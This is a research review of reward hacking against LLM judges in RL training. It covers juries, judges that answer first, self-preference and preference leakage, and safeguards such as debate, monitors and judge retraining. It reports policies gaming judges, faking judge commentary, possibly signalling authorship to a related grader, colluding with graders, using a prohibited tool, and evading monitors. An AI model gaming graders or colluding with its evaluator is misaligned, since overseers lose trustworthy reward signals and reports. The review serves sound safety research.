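Requiring a unanimous vote helps a great deal when the judges are unsure, but most of that benefit disappears once the policy has learned to convince each of them. Assuming that the judges vote independently favours the jury, because unanimous mistakes would be more common if the judges agreed more often than chance. In Zhou's main experiment, all three judges accepted 581 of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their votes had been independent.

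The proof does not show that a policy can always reach answers that every judge is almost certain to accept. It also fails if any judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as the signal grows. A feature that identifies one model family's answers may well raise the score from that family's judge while lowering the other judges' scores or leaving them unchanged. The result therefore applies to shared biases, such as a preference for a confident tone, and not to self-preference.

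A non-monotone rule could in principle avoid the problem, for instance by rejecting answers that win unusually strong approval, but it would also reject many of the best answers.

### When the policy has few errors to exploit

Zhou's most dramatic figures come from a policy that was usually wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the accuracy is

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

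where FPR is the judge's false-positive rate and FNR is the share of right answers it rejects. Even a judge that accepts everything cannot produce a gap larger than 1 − a. Zhou compared this ceiling, calculated from the accuracy before training, with the gap afterwards:

| Setting | Accuracy before training (%) | Ceiling on gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
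|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 21 | 79 | 74 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32 | 68 | 62 | 93 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 84 | 16 | 9 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89 | 11 | −4 | – |

With reasoning allowed, the gap was small only because the policy made few errors. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A developer with an accurate policy may see little harm on average but have almost no protection on the problems the policy cannot solve.

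The ceiling also changes when accuracy changes. Zhou's policies kept roughly the same accuracy throughout training. In Rentschler and Roberts' longer runs, accuracy fell, so a larger gap became possible.

Training also doesn't always exploit the judge's weakness. Zhou repeated the single-judge experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, it fell slightly. The policy also wrote longer answers in the three inflated runs. Zhou checked two of these with a Qwen judge that was not used in training, and it accepted more of the wrong answers in both. A developer who trained only once would have had a good chance of seeing no problem and concluding that the judge was safe.

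### Having the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy keeps a single judge but requires it to write down its own final answer before comparing that answer with the policy's. The judge accepts only if the two match. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B accepted the trained policy's wrong answers under four procedures.

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Score the policy's answer | 90.6 | 1,319 |
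| Recompute the solution, and reject if uncertain | 71.9 | 128 |
| Commit to an answer first, with the policy's answer in view | 1.2 | 128 |
| Solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0 | 1,319 |

Telling a judge to recompute produced very different results from telling it to answer first, although the two instructions sound similar. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which a judge that has not committed to an answer tends towards the one it is shown. The sample of 128 problems contained only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% represents roughly one mistake, but the larger test, in which the judge solved problems without seeing the answer, supports the result. A Llama judge also improved, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers when it committed to its own answer first.

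This works because a judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%. The judge told to recompute accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, so it cannot have been working independently.

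The protection held when Zhou trained the policy with rewards from the judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the reward prevented inflation without teaching the policy to solve more problems. With the Gemma policy, a Qwen3-4B judge of this kind accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers in all three runs. In those Gemma runs, though, the solving judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra reasoning, which also helped the judges in Liu and colleagues' training runs.

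Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having judges select the best of 16 programs and comparing the judges' acceptance rate with the share that passed hidden tests. Writing a solution first cut the gap from 38 percentage points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

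Errors that the judge and policy share could also weaken the protection. If the two models come from the same family, they may make the same mistakes more often than unrelated models would, and the judge would accept those wrong answers. The bound still limits how many it can accept, but the limit is loose on problems that the judge usually gets wrong.

When the judge answers the question before reading a response, its verdict depends only on whether the two final answers match. Headings, stock phrases and a confident tone therefore have no effect, whichever model family they come from, and no jury offers that protection against self-preference. But the method works only when there is a final answer to match. Two good replies to the showerhead question could recommend the same vinegar soak in different words, with different cautions, and an exact comparison would reject one of them. Zhou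 suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests before reading an open-ended output, but has not tried it. A rubric would also bring the judge's own preferences back into the reward, since a judge that favors its family's usual cautions could write them into the criteria.

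## Whether a policy graded by its own family could learn to signal its authorship

Advice, essays and most other open-ended text have no final answer that a judge could work out first and compare with the policy's. The judge has to score the text itself, including any features that reveal which model wrote it. If the judge belongs to the policy's family and favours text that looks like the family's own, the policy could earn reward by making its authorship easier to recognise.

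### Style drift, learned markers and deliberate signals

A policy's outputs could become more recognisable during training for three different reasons, which would be hard to tell apart by reading its text.

One possibility is that the policy drifts towards the judge's style, which can happen without the judge recognising its own family's writing. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models (2025)* points out that a model may treat a certain style as good, and so both write in it and reward it. If Claude values cautions like the one in its showerhead answer, it will reward them whoever wrote them, and a policy trained against it will add more. To establish drift, a researcher would show that the feature spreads during training and that the judge rewards it just as much in text labelled as another family's.

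A learned marker raises the score because it leads the judge to treat the text as its own family's. The policy can learn one without any information about the judge, since GRPO reinforces whatever was in high-scoring outputs. Evidence for such a marker has to tie the reward to authorship. Adding the marker to otherwise identical answers should raise the score from a judge of that family but not from equally capable judges of other families. The gain should disappear when the researcher labels the answers as another model's. The marker should also spread faster in runs with the family judge than in matched runs with an unrelated one.

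A policy signals deliberately only if it represents who is grading it and includes the marker for that reason. Its use of the marker should then depend on what the prompt says about the grader. But that dependence could also be a trained habit, if training prompts named the grader and only some graders rewarded the marker. A better test would describe the grader in a way that did not appear in training and check whether the policy's outputs changed. The evidence would be stronger if the policy also wrote out reasoning about the grader, or if researchers could change its output by altering its internal representation of the grader.

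No published training run appears to show a learned authorship marker or deliberate signalling. Whether either could happen depends on the training signal and on how judges treat text from their own model family.

### Why an equal bonus has no effect

GRPO compares outputs with one another, so favouritism towards the policy's family matters only if the judge favours some of the policy's outputs more than others. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good outputs for one prompt. If the judge adds 0.3 to all eight scores, the group's average also rises by 0.3, so every output still scores the average and the policy learns nothing from the bonus.

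Now suppose only two of the eight answers are recognisable enough to earn the extra 0.3. The average rises by 0.075, and the standard deviation is about 0.13. Those two get advantages of about +1.73, and the other six get about −0.58. As in the showerhead example, a bonus of only 0.03 gives the same advantages.

Training therefore acts on differences in recognisability, whereas most static tests report an average bias, such as the extra family support that Awuni and colleagues measured. A judge could give a large, equal bonus to everything its family writes without changing the policy, while a much smaller average bias could change it considerably if it fell on a few highly recognisable outputs. An equal bonus cancels out when the judge gives numerical scores, but when the judge only accepts or rejects, it can still push borderline outputs over the threshold.

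Differences in quality, and random variation in the judge's scoring, weaken the effect. If scores vary within the group with a standard deviation of σ for reasons unrelated to authorship, and a share p of the outputs earns a bonus of b, the average gap in advantage between recognisable outputs and the rest is roughly

b / √(σ² + b²p(1 − p))

For two recognisable outputs in eight, this gives the following average advantages:

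| Other variation in scores (σ) | Bonus 0.3: recognisable / others | Bonus 0.03: recognisable / others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 0.05 | +1.62 / −0.54 | +0.44 / −0.15 |
| 0.5 | +0.44 / −0.15 | +0.045 / −0.015 |

With realistic variation, then, shrinking the bonus helps. But because the variation has no consistent direction, it slows the learning of a marker without preventing it. When σ is 0.5, the effect of the larger bonus reaches two standard errors after about 60 outputs. The smaller bonus takes about 6,000 outputs, which a run with 256 outputs per step would produce in about 23 steps. These estimates assume that recognisable outputs are neither better nor worse than the others.

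As the marker spreads, outputs gain less from including it and lose more from omitting it. If seven of eight equally good outputs contain it, each of those seven gets only +0.38, while the one without it gets −2.65, as if it were seriously flawed.

For a marker to spread in this way:

- the judge must recognise its family's text, or at least react to the features that identify it;
- it must give higher scores because of those features;
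- the policy's outputs for the same prompt must differ in how recognisable they are;
- the features must survive any paraphrasing, steering or other mitigation.

### Evidence that recognition is weak

Published results on self-recognition conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* describes two other results alongside Panickssery and colleagues' positive finding. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because models chose whichever answer they judged best. Laine and colleagues found clearly above-chance recognition, but only in some models.

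Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that language models mostly could not tell which model had written a text. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and then every model tried to identify which model wrote each text. When the models chose from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They attributed 97.7% of the longer texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them.

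The models did no better when asked only whether they had written a text. Their accuracy averaged 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones, but a model that always answered no would have scored 90%.

This test may understate what the models can detect, because it depends on how readily they claim authorship. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never did. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards answering no, reasoning that it shouldn't claim authorship without certainty. A judge that never claims authorship could still score familiar text higher.

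Bai and colleagues also found that the models' reasoning often associated high-quality writing with GPT and Claude. A judge that makes this association might reward text for resembling the writing of GPT or Claude rather than that of its own family. A policy from any family could then learn to imitate that writing, so the resemblance would not signal shared authorship with the judge.

Internal measurements suggest that the ability to recognise one's own text varies between models. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model? (2026)* examined 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. In 13 of them, the model's internal representations set its own messages apart. Six of those 13 still did not recognise their own messages, and no model without this difference did. Replacing a few coordinates of the representation removed the recognition in the models where this was tried. The paper studies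 conversations that mix text from users, documents and tools, which may offer different clues from the unlabelled texts given to a judge.

Post-training also seems to affect whether a model can recognise its own text. *From Implicit to Explicit (2025)* describes work by Ackerman and colleagues in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B did so across several tasks, while the base version did poorly. Panickssery and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can add the ability. A developer who retrains a judge on its family's outputs could therefore give it this ability, even if earlier static tests found no sign of it.

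### Preference leakage between related models

A judge may favour its family without recognising it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the bias of that name, which arises when a developer trains one model on another's text and then uses the model that wrote the text, or a relative of it, as the judge.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used pretrained versions of the students to avoid earlier instruction tuning on other models' text. The three teachers then judged pairs of students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

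For each student in a pair, the leakage score takes its win rate from its own teacher and compares it with the average of its win rates from both teachers:

(win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The score for the pair is the mean of the two results. If each student won 62% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 38% according to the other, the score would be 24%.

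The average score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, so much of the effect may come from differences between Gemini and the other two teachers rather than from a general tendency to favor one's own students.

Li and colleagues then used the Mistral models trained on text from GPT-4o and Gemini to vary how the judge was related to the model that supplied the training text.

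| Relationship to the judge | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the judge's text, same prompts reused | 19.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the judge's text, different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

Text that had passed through an intermediate model carried almost as much of the bias as text taken directly from the judge. Being in the same model family mattered much less, especially across generations. A developer who wants to keep a policy independent of its judge should therefore check where the policy's fine-tuning data came from as well as who made the two models. Leakage also rose with the share of synthetic text in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

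The judges favoured their own students' outputs but did not seem able to recognise them. When asked to identify these outputs, the judges had accuracies ranging from 29.8% to 53.2%, which Li and colleagues describe as close to guessing. A BERT classifier, a much smaller model that they trained for this task, identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the outputs contained plenty of evidence about their source.

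This result means that a policy could learn a marker of its authorship in more cases, since even a judge that fails every self-recognition test could reward one. It also makes drift harder to rule out, because a GPT-4o judge might prefer GPT-4o's style for qualities it rates highly, without internally identifying the author.

In one comparison, Li and colleagues came close to training against a judge. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, had each teacher choose between two responses to each instruction, and trained the student on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students copied the teacher's text. A judge's choices can therefore pass on some of its preferences even without its text. But one round of DPO on a fixed dataset exerts little pressure, so leakage could be higher in a long run where the judge scores new outputs at every step.

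### Whether rewriting removes the leakage

Paraphrasing leaves many signs of authorship in place, so Li and colleagues tested which kinds the judges rewarded. They had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' responses to remove one kind at a time while keeping the meaning.

| Students compared | Original (%) | Style removed (%) | Formatting removed (%) | Wording changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 17.5 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
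| Llama and Gemini | 18.8 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

At best, the rewriting halved the leakage. Results were less encouraging in a second test, which used human-labelled comparisons involving students of GPT-4. Li and colleagues measured how often the GPT-4 judge wrongly preferred its student's answer and subtracted how often it wrongly preferred the other answer. Paraphrasing barely changed this difference, from 17.8 points to 18.7. Having the judge reason first reduced it to 15.6.

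The most effective method was contextual calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores using a separate set of examples and cut the difference to 7.3 points. If the adjustment amounts to subtracting a fixed amount from every related model's score, it could work well for a leaderboard but would do nothing in GRPO. The subtraction would cancel within the group, just as an equal bonus does, and the judge would still reward the more recognisable outputs.

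### Mixed evidence on family favouritism

Several other studies find that judges favour related models. *Play Favorites (2025)* compared the scores that nine models gave one another with expert human ratings on almost 600 prompts, and found both self-preference and family preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) examined judging against rubrics and warned that the bias could hinder development when models help to improve their successors. Among judges that read both images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias (2026)* found that nine of twelve scores between different Qwen-based models were higher than expected. Six would be typical without a family effect, so this is suggestive at most.

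In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, the Gemma and Llama judges were 3.8 and 2.6 points more generous to smaller models from their own families than the other judges were, while the Qwen judge was harsher. These differences don't show whether a judge would distinguish between two outputs from the same small model.

Studies in more applied settings have mostly found no clear self-preference. On a child-safety benchmark, *CAREBench (2026)* found no strong pattern of judges reporting fewer failures for their own family. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when used alone, which was also the least stable judge and agreed least with human annotators. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as coding agents and found that neither rated its own company's code more favourably. Style may affect judgments of code and safety less than judgments of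 essays. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and other questions with definite answers, and more on writing and programming.

The remaining requirement is that a policy's outputs vary in how recognisable they are. Nobody appears to have measured this variation among several outputs that one policy writes for the same prompt. In Mahbub and Feng's harmful cases, judges recognised some of their own answers and missed others, so recognisability does vary, but those answers were to different questions. Some of the variation would come from the questions, and that part would disappear within a GRPO group, where every output answers the same prompt.

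### What developers have tested

Developers have a practical reason to look for family favouritism, because they often use their own models to check new ones. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic names the risk that a Claude grader might, intentionally or accidentally, collude with a model it recognises as Claude. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks.)

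To test for self-preference, Anthropic had Claude models score records of an agent's actions. Some records included unacceptable actions, such as the agent expanding its own permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each record to either Claude or another company's model, and Anthropic measured whether the grader was more lenient when the prompt named Claude.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when its system prompt included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed some favouritism in three of four test variants. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the score difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it was below 0.1 points and not significantly different from zero.

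These results are reassuring about labels but provide little evidence about unlabelled signs of authorship, which Anthropic deliberately excluded by using records from a model that was not among the graders. A judge from the policy's own family could therefore pass this test and still reward recognisable phrasing. In training, a label would normally apply to every output in the group, so any leniency it produced would cancel out.

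Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists no separate self-preference test in its table of contents, but it does report behaviour relevant to deliberate signalling. Analyses of the model's activations found cases in which it was aware of a grader without mentioning one in its written reasoning. In one case, outside training, the model fetched a web page with a tool its instructions prohibited, and an automatic description of its activations suggested it was considering how a grader would see this. Such descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview card that a similar technique may invent details.

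Anthropic also reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. In some, the model tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred rather than do the task it had been given. This involves representing the grader and acting on that representation, which is part of what deliberate signalling would require. Anthropic reported no attempt to signal authorship, and it found significantly less self-serving bias than in earlier models.

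The tools that summarised those episodes ran on Claude Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, argues that when evaluators come largely from the model's own family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A marker that made every judge in a family more lenient could have the same effect on auditors from that family. An auditor from another family, or a simple classifier like the one Li and colleagues trained, would be less exposed to this problem.

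### Hidden traits and a shared base model

Models with a common base can pass traits to one another through text that seems unrelated to those traits. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model instructed to love cats wrote lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

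Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

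The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model, fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in fine-tuning. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining (2026)* found a more reliable effect with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. The teacher and student shared a base model. After about 5,000 samples, every student gave the chosen animal a higher probability than a matched control did, with median increases of 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the animal.

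On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning in that the student learns from a related model's assessment of the student's outputs. But the teacher in distillation provides a full set of probabilities at every token, whereas a judge usually gives one score for the whole output. Kim and Choi's experiments used such scores, and the transfer was correspondingly small and irregular.

In all of these experiments, a trait passes from the teacher or judge to the student. An authorship signal has to go the other way, from the policy's text to the judge. Subliminal learning could make a policy more like a related judge, which would count as drift, and that resemblance might earn it more reward. But the experiments don't show that a policy can put a signal in its text that a related judge will detect.

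Anthropic tested for hidden content in Mythos Preview's written reasoning by fine-tuning two copies of its base model on mathematics tasks. One was trained on the original reasoning and the other on paraphrases, which should have erased anything hidden in word choice or punctuation. The two performed about equally well, which is good evidence that the original wording hid little that helped solve the problems. But the test would not detect an authorship marker, because a marker would not help solve them.

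### Pressures against an authorship signal

A KL penalty is much better at preventing a new marker from spreading than at preventing an existing habit from growing. In the earlier example, a tell rose from 2% of outputs to 53%. With the same bonus and penalty, a marker that started in one output in a million would rise only to about one in 18,000. Even without a penalty, the policy has to write the marker by chance before training can reinforce it, which is the same limit that low exposure places on other exploits. A learned signal would therefore most likely be made up of things the family already writes, such as its usual cautions and layouts.

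A policy with information about its grader could deliberately insert a marker of its authorship instead of producing one only by chance. The marker would work only if the judge already responded to it, because a judge with fixed weights cannot learn a new convention from the policy during the training run. The policy also has no obvious way to identify in advance which features affect the judge's scores.

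Rewarding true quality works against any marker that makes an answer worse. If a repeated caution lowers the judge's score by 0.1 for usefulness and raises it by 0.06 for familiarity, training will make the caution rarer. This doesn't prevent markers that leave quality unchanged, like a favourite opening phrase, and it depends on the judge detecting the loss of quality.

A policy may also have easier ways to raise its score. The family effects in most studies amount to a few percentage points. The policies trained by Zhou and by Liu and colleagues found exploits that also worked on judges from other developers. Neither exploit needed the judge to identify the author, and either would raise the score far more than a small bonus for familiar style. A policy can also combine a general exploit with a signal of its authorship in the same output and gain from both.

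Scores from unrelated judges can help show whether a policy has learned to signal its authorship. If its score rises because its authorship is recognisable, scores from judges in other families should not rise as well. Zhou's Qwen policy closed about as much of the gap to full acceptance with a Gemma judge as with a larger Qwen judge, so it did not show this pattern.

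## Safeguards that have been tested while a policy was training

Scores from unrelated judges can reveal an exploit, but the policy will keep learning it unless the developer changes the training signal. In published runs, researchers have changed the signal by adding a critic that argues against each output, by penalising outputs that a monitor flags, and by retraining the judge as the policy changes. These experiments show how well each safeguard works against other exploits, since none was designed to study self-preference.

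### Debate training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model from the same family, and its weights stayed fixed.

The policy plays two roles, each with its own prompt. As "Alice" it solves a problem, and as "Bob" it reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the remaining share, so if six of the eight votes favor Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

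In the baseline runs, the judge scored Alice's solution without a critique. In a third set, the reward came from the answer key, which shows roughly what this policy could achieve with a perfect judge. The other runs used the key only as an independent check.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7 | Stays near the peak |
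| Answer key | 77.3 | Levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The two-point gain is small, and the stability afterwards probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

The baseline judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. By 30% through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the policy did not start adding such commentary, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

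Some of the delay may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, Bob often invented mistakes and the judge accepted his claims. Letting Alice reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of the standard debate.

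In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only Alice's first answer, so a dishonest critique does harm only if it distorts her reward. They also point out that debate works only if both players try to win, since two cooperating players could fool the judge.

Two simpler designs did not help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, and a critic that was not trained alongside the policy was no better than no critic.

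The policy and judge were both Gemini models, so the judge's preference for its own family's writing could have affected these rewards, but nobody measured this. Bob, the critic, gains whenever Alice's score falls, so he might learn to attack a stock caution that the judge overrates, though this would work only if his objection persuaded the judge. Bob also writes in the family's style, so his arguments might be as familiar to the judge as Alice's answer. He would often have no definite error to point to when the task is an essay or a request for advice.

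### Monitors that penalise or remove outputs

A monitor flags suspicious outputs without changing the main reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares two kinds: an LLM judge given a general description of reward hacking, and an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using ten random seeds for each condition. They built a coding task with a loophole in its tests, a medical chat task that rewarded agreeing with patients, and a biography task that rewarded detail even when it was false. The policy learned to exploit all three without any seeded exploits. For the independent check on the coding task, they labelled each use of the loophole and measured how many problems the policy could solve once they had closed it.

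Training can penalize an output in proportion to a monitor's score, apply a fixed penalty when the score is above a threshold, or drop flagged outputs from the update (screening). With a fixed penalty, most coding runs still ended in reward hacking, whichever monitor the researchers used.

They then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The 70% and 90% accurate versions matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. With the 90% version, using the loophole had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Random mistakes gave the policy no pattern to learn, whereas the real monitors made mistakes on particular kinds of output.

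The distinction between random and systematic errors also applies to debiased judges. Two judges could make the same number of mistakes on a static test, but one judge's mistakes might be random while the other's are concentrated on answers in the style of its own model family. Random mistakes would mostly slow training down, while the concentrated ones would push the policy toward that style.

The policy also solved more of the test problems when it trained against a more capable judge, at 19.4% with GLM 5.1 as the monitor and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. As in Zhou's experiments, the policy's exploits also worked on judges it had never trained against. In three runs, the Qwen monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges from other developers fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs.

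Light penalties did not stop the hacking, while heavy ones suppressed it more often but led the policy to learn mainly about the monitor. With a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers. Screening with a probe avoided the changes in the policy's activations that had made probes less reliable, but some runs still exploited mistakes the probe had made from the start. Screening with a judge did not help.

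Problem difficulty affected how often runs hacked the coding task, even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run did so on the hardest set of problems, compared with 60% on the easiest.

For the other two tasks, the researchers combined these lessons by making the monitors flag more outputs, replacing some hard problems with easier ones, and using either a stronger judge or a probe with screening.

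| Task | Monitor | Change in reward hacking compared with no monitor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | LLM judge | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 |
| Biographies | LLM judge | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both monitors, the judge and the probe, reduced the policy's exploit rate to that of a policy trained without the loophole. In biographies, the judge also suppressed nearly all the false detail, but the probe did not, probably because it caught only about 30% of the exploits that appeared while the policy was training, compared with 68% of those in the probe's own training data.

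A developer could build a monitor to detect and penalise the model family's telltale features. The policy would then be training against that monitor too, so a drop in the features it detects would be little evidence about the rest. A classifier kept out of the reward is more useful because it can still provide an independent measurement.

### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

All of these judges and monitors stayed fixed while the policy changed. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a fixed judge goes out of date. They used three training methods to fine-tune three models as judges on answers from older, weaker models. The judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs written by newer, stronger models. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, much as all the outputs in a GRPO group do.

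On olympiad-style mathematics, all nine judges were less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on older answers. For two of the three models, continuing to train an old judge worked about as well as training a new one from scratch. Most judges also lost accuracy, by up to ten points, on questions they had not seen in training, so training on new answers to old questions may not be enough.

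This was a static test, since none of the models had trained against the judges. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, added the training. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main reward models had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion stood in for human raters. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
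2. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on the labelled pairs.
4. A policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point ended with gold scores below zero, but by the fourth round, policies at the same distance still had positive scores. The improvement slowed after the third round, and slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design Wolf and colleagues tried.

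The best design trained the reward model on the pairs from every round and restarted the policy from its original weights each time. When training instead continued from the latest policy, the policy exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered. Updating the judge therefore does not undo what the policy has already learned.

Retraining lags because each new reward model learns from the previous policy's outputs, then stays fixed while the next policy's outputs become less like them. In every round, the reward model's scores at first became similar to the gold model's, then diverged again as training continued. *Cooper* (2025) shortens the lag by updating the policy and the reward model in the same training step, but its reward model also takes a reference answer as input, which most open-ended tasks lack.

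The source of the labels matters even more for self-preference. Wolf and colleagues' gold model both labelled the pairs and measured the result, so the new labels were always right by the experiment's own standard. If the labels came from a judge that favours its own model family, retraining would teach the new judge the same preference on more recent text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a less visible form of reward hacking. A developer could avoid this by taking labels from known answers or from people who cannot see which model wrote the text.

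Another approach is to find the judge's weaknesses before the policy does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to produce outputs that a reward model overrates, then adds these outputs to the reward model's training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit and trained better policies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that policies trained with such reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and that an LLM judge preferred their answers. The judge's preference is weak evidence of quality, given the high marks that GPT-4.1 gave to a policy that refused ordinary requests.

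In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) have one policy search for exploits in a fixed reward model while an "auditor" learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activations. During the real training run, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious outputs. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped suppress others. This would be valuable for tells that nobody has listed, but Beigi and colleagues did not test any such tells.

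### A test for self-preference

None of these methods tells a developer whether a particular debiased judge is safe to train against. For any bias correction, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward, tracking features other than the one it suppresses, reporting how the spread of scores changes, and repeating the test with policies of different origins. A test for self-preference could follow these steps:

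1. Choose one policy from the judge's family and one from an unrelated family, with no training text from the judge's family.
2. Choose factual questions with known answers, and ask for a paragraph of explanation before each answer. Mathematics leaves less room for style.
3. Have each policy write 64 answers per question, and let the original and the debiased judge each select the best one.
4. Train each policy with GRPO against the original judge, the debiased judge and the answer key. With five seeds, this takes 30 short runs.
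5. Measure every policy before and after training, on new questions.

Best-of-N selection takes little compute and could rule out a bad correction early, but only the GRPO runs can reveal exploits that the policy does not already write. If the training recipe does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, the developer should rescale the two judges' scores to the same spread so that both have equally strong effects on the policy.

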